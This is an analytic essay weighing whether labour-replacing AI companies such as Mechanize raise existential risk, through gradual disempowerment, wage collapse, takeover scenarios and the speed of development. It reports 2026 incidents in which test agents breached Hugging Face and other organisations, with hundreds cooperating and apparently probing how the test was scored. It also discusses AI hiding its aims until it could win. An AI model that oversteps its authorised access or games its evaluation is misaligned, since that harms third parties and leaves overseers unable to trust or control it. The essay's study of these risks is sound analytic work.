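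In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent and the forecasters 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark was forecasting a different event, which, as the equation shows, could happen without growth in effective compute tripling.

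### Companies that start with research

Some companies don't separate automating ordinary jobs from automating AI research. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation, which he wants to make the most automated AI lab in the world. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company plans to automate its own research first and to develop new learning algorithms. Tworek imagines small teams using agents to do work that used to take whole organisations.

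Core Automation also aims to replace workers, specifically AI researchers. If its plan succeeds, it will directly improve the process of developing AI, whereas most of Mechanize's intended market is outside AI research. Core Automation is therefore more worrying as a possible cause of an intelligence explosion, even though Mechanize's plan to automate the whole economy would take far more people's jobs. This comparison is based on the companies' stated plans, but Mechanize's environments were already improving the labs' coding models when Core Automation had announced little more than a plan.

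Barnett still doubts that AI will improve itself rapidly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the 2026 debate over recursive self-improvement, he said that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way. Cunningham and colleagues agree that a shortage of good data could prevent an acceleration, and note that researchers are only beginning to learn how to build better environments for reinforcement learning. Barnett's company, Mechanize, builds those environments. If data is the tighter bottleneck, the company is helping to remove one of his reasons for doubting rapid self-improvement. If compute is tighter, better environments will do less to speed up research, and automating ordinary jobs may contribute more through the chips that the revenue buys.

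## How replacing workers could weaken human control

Labour-replacing AI could lead to an existential catastrophe through an intelligence explosion, but also through a slower process. Companies and governments could give more and more work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until people can no longer influence the institutions they depend on. This would require neither superintelligence nor a sudden takeover. Kulveit made this objection to Mechanize, and he and his co-authors had published the full argument about three months before the company launched.

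### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence the systems without trying, because none of the systems can work without people. For example, a government that lets its workers starve loses tax revenue and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to underrate, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

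People can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers can pay because they have jobs too. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want unless people get money some other way.

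Companies would be under pressure to replace workers with AI. An accountant takes years to train, but a company can copy a trained AI system and run it day and night. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such duties when they use AI. Once young people expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will study it, and the resulting shortage of accountants will give firms another reason to automate. A company that kept all its workers could lose customers to a competitor that replaced some of its own.

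Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that attributes public education and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs police who obey, and police sometimes refuse. AI that generated the revenue, watched the population and operated the weapons would end governments' dependence on people. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

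Culture has depended on people because ideas spread only if people adopt them, and a community that adopts very destructive ideas tends to fail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls it a great point that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears once AI makes their labour obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The example is limited because Sydney did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

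These systems may not be able to correct each other, because each remedy relies more heavily on an institution that is itself losing its need for people. Suppose most jobs disappear, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their profits fighting the tax, much as the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and public attitudes. If the government instead bans AI propaganda, it gains power over what people hear.

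Replacing workers with AI would remove one strong reason for institutions to serve people. Law, habit and sympathy would remain, and countries that live off natural resources give some evidence of how strongly these lead institutions to serve people.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country with labour-replacing AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Such a government earns little from building schools, so it often doesn't build them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and people still have to pump, ship and guard it.

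Rentier states have turned out very differently from one another, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt. Norway did better still and now has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

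A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about resources. The paper's authors replied by citing research that traces the character of a state to the source of its revenue. The objection is fair, and Oman is evidence against any claim that states with no need of taxpayers must neglect their people. The comparison supports the weaker claim that such states can neglect their people, and that whether they do depends on their institutions and on what they have to fear.

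Neither the threat of revolt nor good institutions are a reliable protection with AI. Surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless, and good institutions take a long time to build. The speed of automation matters here mainly because a country that automates its economy over fifty years has longer to build them than one that does so in ten. Mechanize may have brought automation forward by a few days, which makes almost no difference to the time available, but an industry that brought full automation forward by a decade would make a difference.

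### Wages when machines can do every job

Barnett published his own gloomy forecast for wages three months before he helped launch Mechanize. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace people in every labour task, including physical ones. He starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

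Y = A × L^a × K^b

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the other inputs, such as buildings and machines. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. If AI can do everything a person can, each AI worker adds to *L* just as a person would.

In a made-up economy of 100 people, both exponents are 0.5, so labour receives half of the output. *K* includes land and energy and stays fixed.

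| Stage | Technology (*A*) | Workers, human and AI (*L*) | Output | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 100 | $10 million | $50,000 |
| AI as a better tool | 2 | 100 | $20 million | $100,000 |
| First full substitutes | 3 | 400 | $60 million | $75,000 |
| Many substitutes | 4 | 10,000 | $400 million | $20,000 |
| Technology stops improving | 4 | 1,000,000 | $4 billion | $2,000 |

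The wage doubles at first because people produce more with better tools and no machine can yet do the whole job. It then falls because each new worker has less land, energy and equipment to work with. By the end, output is 400 times its starting level, and the 100 people earn 0.005 per cent of it. If these inputs had grown as fast as the number of workers, the final wage would have been $200,000, so the result depends on scarcity as much as on automation.

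Barnett thinks scarcity will eventually push wages down. AI may help people build factories faster and invent new technology, which could keep wages high for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and investment can't create more land. Owners will keep adding AI workers as long as each earns more than it costs to run, which may be less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett estimated the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He says these are guesses, but they fit badly with Besiroglu's assurance at the launch that wages would rise.

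The usual reply is that people will still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning they give up less by doing it than AI would. Barnett agrees that this guarantees people some work, but points out that the work may not pay enough to buy food.

The economist Restrepo is more optimistic about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, the wage for a job settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If that computing power could earn $30,000 elsewhere, no employer will pay a person more than $30,000, but the person may well earn close to that. Total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy, the scarcity Barnett has in mind. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory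 council, expects AI to ease such shortages.

Economists agree more about how AGI would affect workers' influence than about how it would affect their pay. Even in Restrepo's model, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero as computing power grows. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI their absence would not matter. Workers could therefore be richer than they are now and still gain nothing by going on strike.

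### Living from property and welfare

Barnett doesn't think low wages would make people poor. Like Besiroglu, he expects them to live on property and welfare, and he adds charity, help from relatives, and a few jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a person. In the example, $4 billion shared among 100 people comes to $40 million each, before the cost of running the machines. An economy that rich could easily support everyone, so anyone who expects mass starvation has to explain why it wouldn't.

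Critics argue that people might lose their property or their benefits. In the forum discussion of Mechanize, one commenter argued that trading with people is profitable when their labour is useful, but that when they have only land and capital to offer, taking those may be more profitable. The commenter compared this to how people treat other species, which they mostly don't trade with. Barnett himself wrote that nobody should rule out expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI might be bad for human welfare if either happened.

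Retired people no longer work, yet few governments seize their savings. This is weak evidence that people would keep their property if nobody worked and machines enforced the law, because retired people vote, have working children, and live under courts and police forces staffed by people who expect to retire themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become destitute.

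Another critic commented that the argument put too much weight on labour. The critic wrote that rulers have always needed peasants to work, yet treated them badly for most of history. In this view, conditions improved when firearms made mass armies worth having, so the danger comes when AI weapons make soldiers unnecessary. One of the paper's authors replied that one kind of power can be used to gain another, as when a state with oil money hires mercenaries. If the critic is right, automating armies threatens human control more than automating offices does, so a maker of autonomous weapons matters more to this route than Mechanize.

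In 2023 Barnett described a similar future with more concern. He wrote that AI's share of economic output might rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent within one to ten years. People would retire and hand real power to AI systems while keeping their titles. The systems' values would drift, and eventually the systems would stop obeying people. He called this outcome, which could end in extinction, somewhat likely and "very bad". He wasn't sure how to prevent it, because it could happen even if developers aligned their systems almost perfectly.

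When critics reminded him of this in 2025, he said he still largely agreed with the forecast but had worded it poorly. He now distinguished violent disempowerment, which he considers wrong and unlikely, from a peaceful transfer of power through law and trade, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral. So he and Kulveit disagree more about whether such a transfer would be a catastrophe than about what may happen. The answer depends largely on whether people give up control freely. A company isn't choosing very freely if it gives up control because its competitors already have, and people born later would have no say in the decision.

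### What would make the loss permanent

People have lost influence before and regained it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose the practical ability to shape important decisions, and they permanently lose any realistic means of getting it back. Measuring how little influence people have at one moment can't show that the loss is permanent.

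In the past, people had some control over their rulers because their rulers needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run by AI might not depend on people in this way. People might no longer be able to revolt, and after two generations without human accountants or engineers, they might not be able to run the economy without AI even if a revolt succeeded. They could reverse the loss of control only while they could still switch the systems off and live without them.

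Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to get food because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Extinction would require an absolute loss. They cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who guessed in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance of humanity gradually ceding control and dying out as a result, though no model or data set supports a number that precise.

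### Helping workers instead of replacing them

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI that imitates people takes away their bargaining power, while AI that augments them by helping them do new things lets them keep it. He wrote that if an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, nobody would have needed to work, but people would still have had only clay pots and ancient medicine. He thought companies had too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. Drago and Laine also want developers to build AI that augments people.

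The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that the same software often replaces some workers' skills and helps other workers. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the streets. Navigation apps automated that skill, so the drivers lost their advantage and many other people could drive for a living. A developer therefore can't always tell in advance whether a product will replace workers or help them. But this argument applies only if people still do part of the job. It doesn't apply to a system that navigates, drives and deals with the passengers, because there is no driver left to help.

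Augmentation also may not preserve human influence for long. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, they could crowd out purely human work while everyone still has a job. For example, an editor might stay employed but approve whatever an AI system drafts. Augmentation protects human control only while the person's judgement changes the result and the employer would notice if the person left. Mechanize's founders expect AI that fully replaces workers to prevail anyway, but even a delay would preserve workers' bargaining power for longer.

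### Criticism and replies

In the fullest published criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. Workers may organise, governments may restrict AI, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. He also expects the largest disruptions to come partly from people's reactions to what they think AI is about to do.

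Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They propose taxes on AI revenue and human oversight of critical decisions, but they describe limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička is right that they describe the pressure to automate in much more detail than the resistance to it. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth loss of human control is less likely, but not necessarily that the outcome would be good, since he also expects major social conflict and doesn't claim that the people resisting would win.

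Other critics think the problem would largely be solved if developers could make AI do what its user wants. Everyone could then ask a loyal AI system whether a policy would leave them powerless, and act on the answer. The paper's reply is that even perfectly loyal assistants might not be enough. An assistant might correctly tell a citizen that only a sweeping reform of government would help, but the citizen would still need millions of others to agree. This is a good answer for ordinary citizens, but a weaker one for heads of government and large shareholders, who could act on the advice themselves.

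A reader of the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims, which is still a fair complaint. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* argued that an AI able to do every job could also make weapons, so a violent takeover would come before any slow decline. Another thought coups and propaganda were more dangerous than lost wages. Drago and Laine agreed that such AI would be dangerous, but replied that if humanity survives it, the economic problem will remain, and that coups become easier once the economy no longer needs most people.

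### What the labour market shows so far

Employment data from 2026 provide little evidence about whether replacing workers weakens human control. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had noticed no effect on jobs at their firms, and the clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found in payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of other workers, by 13 per cent in their first report in August 2025. Rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain part of the gap.

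A large rise in unemployment would be weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because people lose jobs in every recession without losing the vote. Low unemployment wouldn't refute it, since people can stay employed while AI makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplied about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares while income tax shrank, governments would be losing one of their main reasons to need their citizens.

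## How faster automation could lower existential risk

Mechanize's founders don't claim that faster automation makes an existential catastrophe less likely. When Patel interviewed two of them in 2025, Erdil said it wasn't clear to them whether speeding AI up or slowing it down made a terrible outcome more likely. Patel asked whether extra speed would help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, or whether it made no difference to the danger and people might as well have cancer cures a year sooner. Erdil chose the second view. thezvi correctly reported that the founders were unsure, so defending Mechanize as good for safety requires arguments other than theirs.

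Erdil doubts that delay would help because he thinks alignment research depends on large amounts of computing power. He said that a researcher limited to the computers of 2016 would have found none of the things that have since proved useful, and that a long pause today would waste time in the same way. But computing power could grow more slowly instead of stopping, which would still give researchers larger models and more time to study each one. They also have plenty left to learn from small models. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one commenter said that a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, would make him noticeably more hopeful.

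### Why the founders expect little danger

The founders are relaxed about the effect of speed partly because they think a violent takeover is unlikely. Erdil told Patel that AI systems would eventually run most of the economy and could probably seize control if they coordinated, but he doubted they would. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, he said, but would gain little from it. AI systems that already earned nearly all the world's income would also gain little by taking the rest, and doing so would damage the laws and norms their own trade relied on.

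Guatemala is an awkward example, since the CIA helped to overthrow its elected government in 1954. Patel's counterexample was the East India Company, which could have kept trading with India's rulers but conquered them instead. He added that conquerors don't have to be united. Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and the Aztecs still lost. thezvi objected that the AI systems would still gain something by taking the remaining resources, and would have no reason to maintain the public goods people need to survive.

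Besiroglu argued that a difference in values isn't enough to cause a war without something else, such as a misjudgement of the other side's strength or a claim on which one side refuses to bargain. Since fighting is wasteful, he expected people and AI systems to negotiate. Patel replied that people who knew they were outmatched might peacefully accept very poor terms. Besiroglu was much less worried about a peaceful transfer, because people could enjoy the products of a far larger economy. But a lasting loss of control is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition even if nobody fights, so ruling out war would still leave much of the risk.

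Erdil's main evidence was the good behaviour of existing models. The founders developed this point in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a superintelligence strange, unintended motives, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. The founders answered that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts all of a model's weights directly, so they compared training to upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

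This criticism of the comparison with evolution is fair, but the comparison with upbringing is not very reassuring either. S.K., who annotated the essay on LessWrong, pointed out that people often break the sexual rules they grew up with. The founders also argued that the bad behaviour in the book's examples, such as blackmail in a test and cheating at coding, is human rather than alien. A reader of Barnett and colleagues replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because people want different things and are often selfish. An AI system with familiar human motives could therefore still be bad for everyone else.

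### Finding faults while AI is weak

The best-known argument that early automation lowers risk is that engineers can make AI safe as they do other technologies, by releasing a version, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next one. Barnett and colleagues note that cars, aeroplanes and electricity all became safer this way, and that language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone finding a general solution to alignment. If companies put AI to work in thousands of offices while it is still weak, its faults will cause financial losses rather than deaths, and developers can correct them before anyone relies on stronger systems.

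Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people will get only one try at safely building AI that can overpower humanity. People can survive a failed experiment with a weaker system and learn from it, but a single failure with one that powerful could kill everyone. Developers can test their methods beforehand only on weaker systems, which have a reason to behave well whatever their aims are, because they couldn't win a fight. In online material for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a dictator by first making a colleague the pretend ruler of a town. He may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still throw him out, but that reveals little about how he would behave with an army.

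The founders doubt that AI will suddenly go from being easy to switch off to being able to take over the world. They expect a long period in which AI systems have partial power, much like Microsoft, which can't take over the world but can't simply be switched off either. During that period, people could observe problems and correct them. The founders give the example of parents who use genetic engineering to have cleverer children. After many generations, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice trouble before then.

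Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answered that a process can be gradual and still allow only one attempt. German troops crossed into France one battalion after another in 1940, but France didn't have time to rebuild its defences between battalions. He also described how a correction can make further corrections impossible. In 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

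An alignment researcher who joined the discussion of the book thought disaster was very unlikely to come without warning. He expects AI systems to do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. To give no warning, each generation would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If things went badly, he wrote, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all". Another commenter replied that developers could fix every fault they saw and still miss one that appears only when an AI system has a real chance to win, because nobody can convincingly fake that chance in a test.

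The two sides agree more than they seem to. The researcher Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often blurs two claims: that the first critical attempt has to succeed, and that people can learn nothing useful before it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader quotes Christiano as expecting researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. Yudkowsky says he has never denied that people can learn something from earlier systems. The two sides still disagree about how well those lessons will carry over. One of Yudkowsky's critics points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. On the other hand, someone who is honest with ten dollars may not be honest with a billion. Nobody has a measurement that settles which comparison is better. S.K.'s main counterexample, in which a lab keeps improving its models and doesn't notice that one has turned against it, comes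 from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

Even if the founders are right about learning from mistakes, it doesn't follow that AI should advance faster. Suppose developers need six months to find and correct a fault, and the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every eight months. By the time the correction is ready, the newest models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as when the fault appeared. If the length doubles every four months instead, they can do tasks about 2.8 times as long, and the correction is more likely to be out of date.

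People can learn from mistakes only if they use AI widely at each level of ability and have enough time at that level to act on what they find. A company that rents a lab's existing model to process invoices helps by giving the model more users. Mechanize's environments bring the next level closer, which leaves people less time at the current one, so the argument defends the invoice company much better than it defends Mechanize.

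### What happened in 2026

Several incidents tested the founders' argument after their essay appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April.

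OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another incident on 20 September. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

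Much of this supports the founders. The faults became visible while the models were still far too weak to threaten humanity, and the companies published their findings and stopped some profitable work to deal with the faults. The agents' apparent interest in the scoring also looks more like reward hacking than a plan to seize power. Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking in 2025 as one of the most plausible future risks, because existing models already did it.

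Other details support their critics. Anthropic disclosed the problem about three months after its first breach, a long delay when new models arrive every few months. OpenAI had another incident within weeks of its August measures. The Hugging Face attack also weakens an argument Erdil made to Patel. Erdil doubted that AI systems would act together as a group, and asked why the young people in an economy don't coordinate against everyone else. Patel answered that copies of one model might find it much easier to cooperate than people do. Hundreds of agents did cooperate in July, but they had the same assignment and no stake in a wider economy, so the attack is only modest evidence about AI systems that work for competing companies.

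The incidents also happened during testing and training, so they don't support the founders' argument that wide use reveals faults. A lab that tested its models carefully could have found these faults without selling the models to anyone. The remedy was then to slow down for a while, which is a setback for a company that wants full automation as soon as possible.

### Unused computing power

Another argument for moving early is that it limits compute overhang, the build-up of computing power that AI developers haven't yet used. If developers stop improving AI for some years while factories go on making chips, they can use all the new chips at once when they start again. AI may then jump from harmless to dangerous, with no intermediate systems for people to study. If developers use the chips as they arrive, AI improves in smaller steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman,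 OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as one reason to start the transition to AGI soon.

The size of the jump depends on how much is spent on chips during the pause. If the computing power available for the largest training run kept growing fourfold each year, close to its rate since 2010, a two-year pause would end with a sixteenfold jump. But that growth comes mostly from AI companies spending more each year, and they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't train larger models. If spending stayed flat and chips improved by 40 per cent a year, the jump would be about twofold. A pause that also limited chip purchases would leave an even smaller overhang.

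Acceleration can create an overhang too. Automation pays for more data centres, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. A large part of that is for AI. If somebody later discovered a much better algorithm, it could run on those data centres immediately. A discovery that would have produced a modest improvement on the computers of 2020 could produce a very large one on the computers of 2030, and the difference would be largest if automation had been profitable in the meantime.

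A year after Altman argued for reducing the overhang of unused computing power, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's production of chips. Someone who wants a smaller overhang has little reason to make the total supply of computing power grow faster, though Altman could argue that OpenAI would use the chips as soon as it had them.

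The overhang argument applies better to Mechanize than to a chip maker, because reinforcement learning environments get more useful work out of existing computers. The argument is stronger if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, since Mechanize would then be gradually bringing out abilities that a lab might otherwise have released all at once. But the benefit doesn't last unless chip production slows. Using up an overhang in 2026 doesn't prevent a new one in 2030, and a sudden jump is most dangerous when AI is close to being able to overpower people.

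### Less time exposed to other dangers

A richer, more advanced civilisation might be better able to deal with existential threats other than AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk is one that people face for as long as they remain in a certain condition. While the world lacks a defence against large asteroids, for example, each year brings a small chance of disaster, and doubling the number of years about doubles that chance. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the first creation of superintelligence, and disappears once the transition is over. Hurrying reduces a state risk but doesn't necessarily reduce a step risk. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

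Faster automation may lower the risk that accumulates before advanced AI arrives while raising the risk from creating it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until advanced AI makes it safe, and that creating such AI adds a one-time risk.

| | Slow development | Fast development |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the world is safe | 50 | 25 |
| State risk over that time | 9.5% | 4.9% |
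| Step risk of creating advanced AI | 5% | 10% |
| **Total risk** | **14.0%** | **14.4%** |

Fast development halves the state risk here, but the total risk still rises slightly because hurrying the transition doubles the step risk. If the step risk had risen only from 5 to 7 per cent, fast development would have been safer.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural dangers together. The risks other than AI add up to about 3.5 per cent for the century, or 0.035 per cent a year if they are spread evenly. Reaching safety a year sooner would then improve the odds of survival only if hurrying raised the risk from AI by less than 0.035 percentage points, for instance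 from 10 per cent to less than 10.035 per cent.

That leaves very little room for a mistake, and it still overstates the benefit of acceleration. Nearly all of the 3.5 per cent comes from engineered pandemics, which better AI could make easier to cause as well as to stop. Ord's numbers are also personal judgements. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely to end civilisation than Ord does would allow more room for a mistake, and someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a thousand would see less to lose by hurrying. A single company has a tiny effect either way. If Mechanize brought safety forward by 15 days, the high end of the rough estimate for a year of its work, it would avoid about a 1 in 70,000 chance of catastrophe from the other dangers.

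The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the most careful version of the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their basic model, the danger in any year depends on the level of technology. The total danger is therefore the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years people spend there, added up across all levels. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at every level, including the most dangerous ones. If technology stagnates permanently at a level with even a small yearly risk, catastrophe is certain eventually.

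Growth also makes people willing to give up more for safety, because as they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that under a wide range of conditions, the yearly existential risk first rises with technology and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, the economist who thought inequality followed a similar path. Faster technological progress may make the next few years more dangerous, but it brings the safer period closer.

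The result holds only if people can eventually make the yearly risk fall quickly towards zero, so spending on safety has to be effective. It also needs reasonably good policy, because a society that ignores danger gains much less from being rich. Aschenbrenner and Trammell note that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails or if faster progress is itself dangerous. Both are plausible for AI. Policy could fail because labs race each other and no government controls all of them. Faster progress could be dangerous because, if alignment research takes a fixed number of years regardless of the economy, halving the time before superintelligence also halves the time for that research.

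Replacing workers raises a further problem for the model, in which the people who grow richer also decide how much to spend on safety. If AI takes over most work and people lose influence over companies and governments, whoever holds power may not want to spend more on protecting them, even if the economy is larger. Growth from better tools for workers would fit the model more closely than the full automation that Mechanize wants.

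The strongest reply is that the risk from AI may last for years. Several companies might own dangerous models for a decade before anyone develops good defences. The danger during that decade would be a state risk, which people could reduce by developing the defences sooner. This is a reason to speed up whatever ends the dangerous period, but general automation would also make the period start sooner. It would shorten the period only if it brought the end forward by more than the start.

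### Whether ordinary work distracts from superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Abramovitch both hoped that labour-replacing AI would be an alternative to superintelligence. It might become one by competing for the same resources, since labs have a limited number of good engineers and chips. If employers will pay well for AI that does the accounts reliably, a lab may use its engineers to make that AI cheaper and more reliable, leaving fewer to work on superintelligence. Investors might also prefer certain profits from office software to an uncertain project that could bring heavy regulation.

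Mechanize's founders don't share this argument's goal of drawing effort away from superintelligence. When Patel asked why developers shouldn't concentrate on intelligence beyond the human range, Erdil said he thought making systems smarter than people was "a good thing to focus on". He objected mainly to treating superintelligence as a useful concept for planning. So if Mechanize does draw effort away from superintelligence, that will be an unintended side effect of the market.

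Customers compete with research for chips, at least for a while. Clubic reported in May 2026 that, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. A chip serving customers can't train a new model at the same time, so this demand must have left less computing power for other work.

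But revenue from customers also pays for more chips. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 to serve customers and 70,000 for research. New demand from offices doubles the number of chips needed to serve customers, so the lab has to move 30,000 out of research, which leaves 40,000. With the extra revenue, it buys another 150,000 chips the next year. Even if only a third of those go to research, research then has 90,000, more than before demand rose.

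The figures for 2026 look much more like the second year of this example than the first. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported over $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion by the end of July. Barber and Denain cite a projection of roughly $19 billion for research computing in 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 couldn't have paid for that, but its revenue by August 2026 could, at least before the cost of serving customers and paying staff.

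The labs are still developing more capable general AI, rather than using their revenue to settle into selling office software. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general model, and in *Research acceleration* it repeated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The labs might have moved even faster without customers to serve, and revenue figures can't rule that out. But investors were already willing to lend and invest on the promise of superintelligence, and ordinary sales now give them evidence that the spending will be profitable.

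The argument would be stronger if the profits went to companies that didn't build general models. A firm that trained small, separate systems for accounting or customs forms might hire engineers who would otherwise join a leading lab, and its profits would pay for more systems of the same kind. But when Mechanize's environments help a leading lab win customers, the lab can spend the profit on its next general model.

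## Whether a company speeds up safety more than danger

Faster automation may bring closer both dangerous AI and the methods that would make it safe. If a company hastened both by a month, the time between them would stay the same. The company's effect on existential risk therefore depends on which it hastens more. People have argued about this kind of choice for more than twenty years, mostly about other technologies.

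### The order in which technologies arrive

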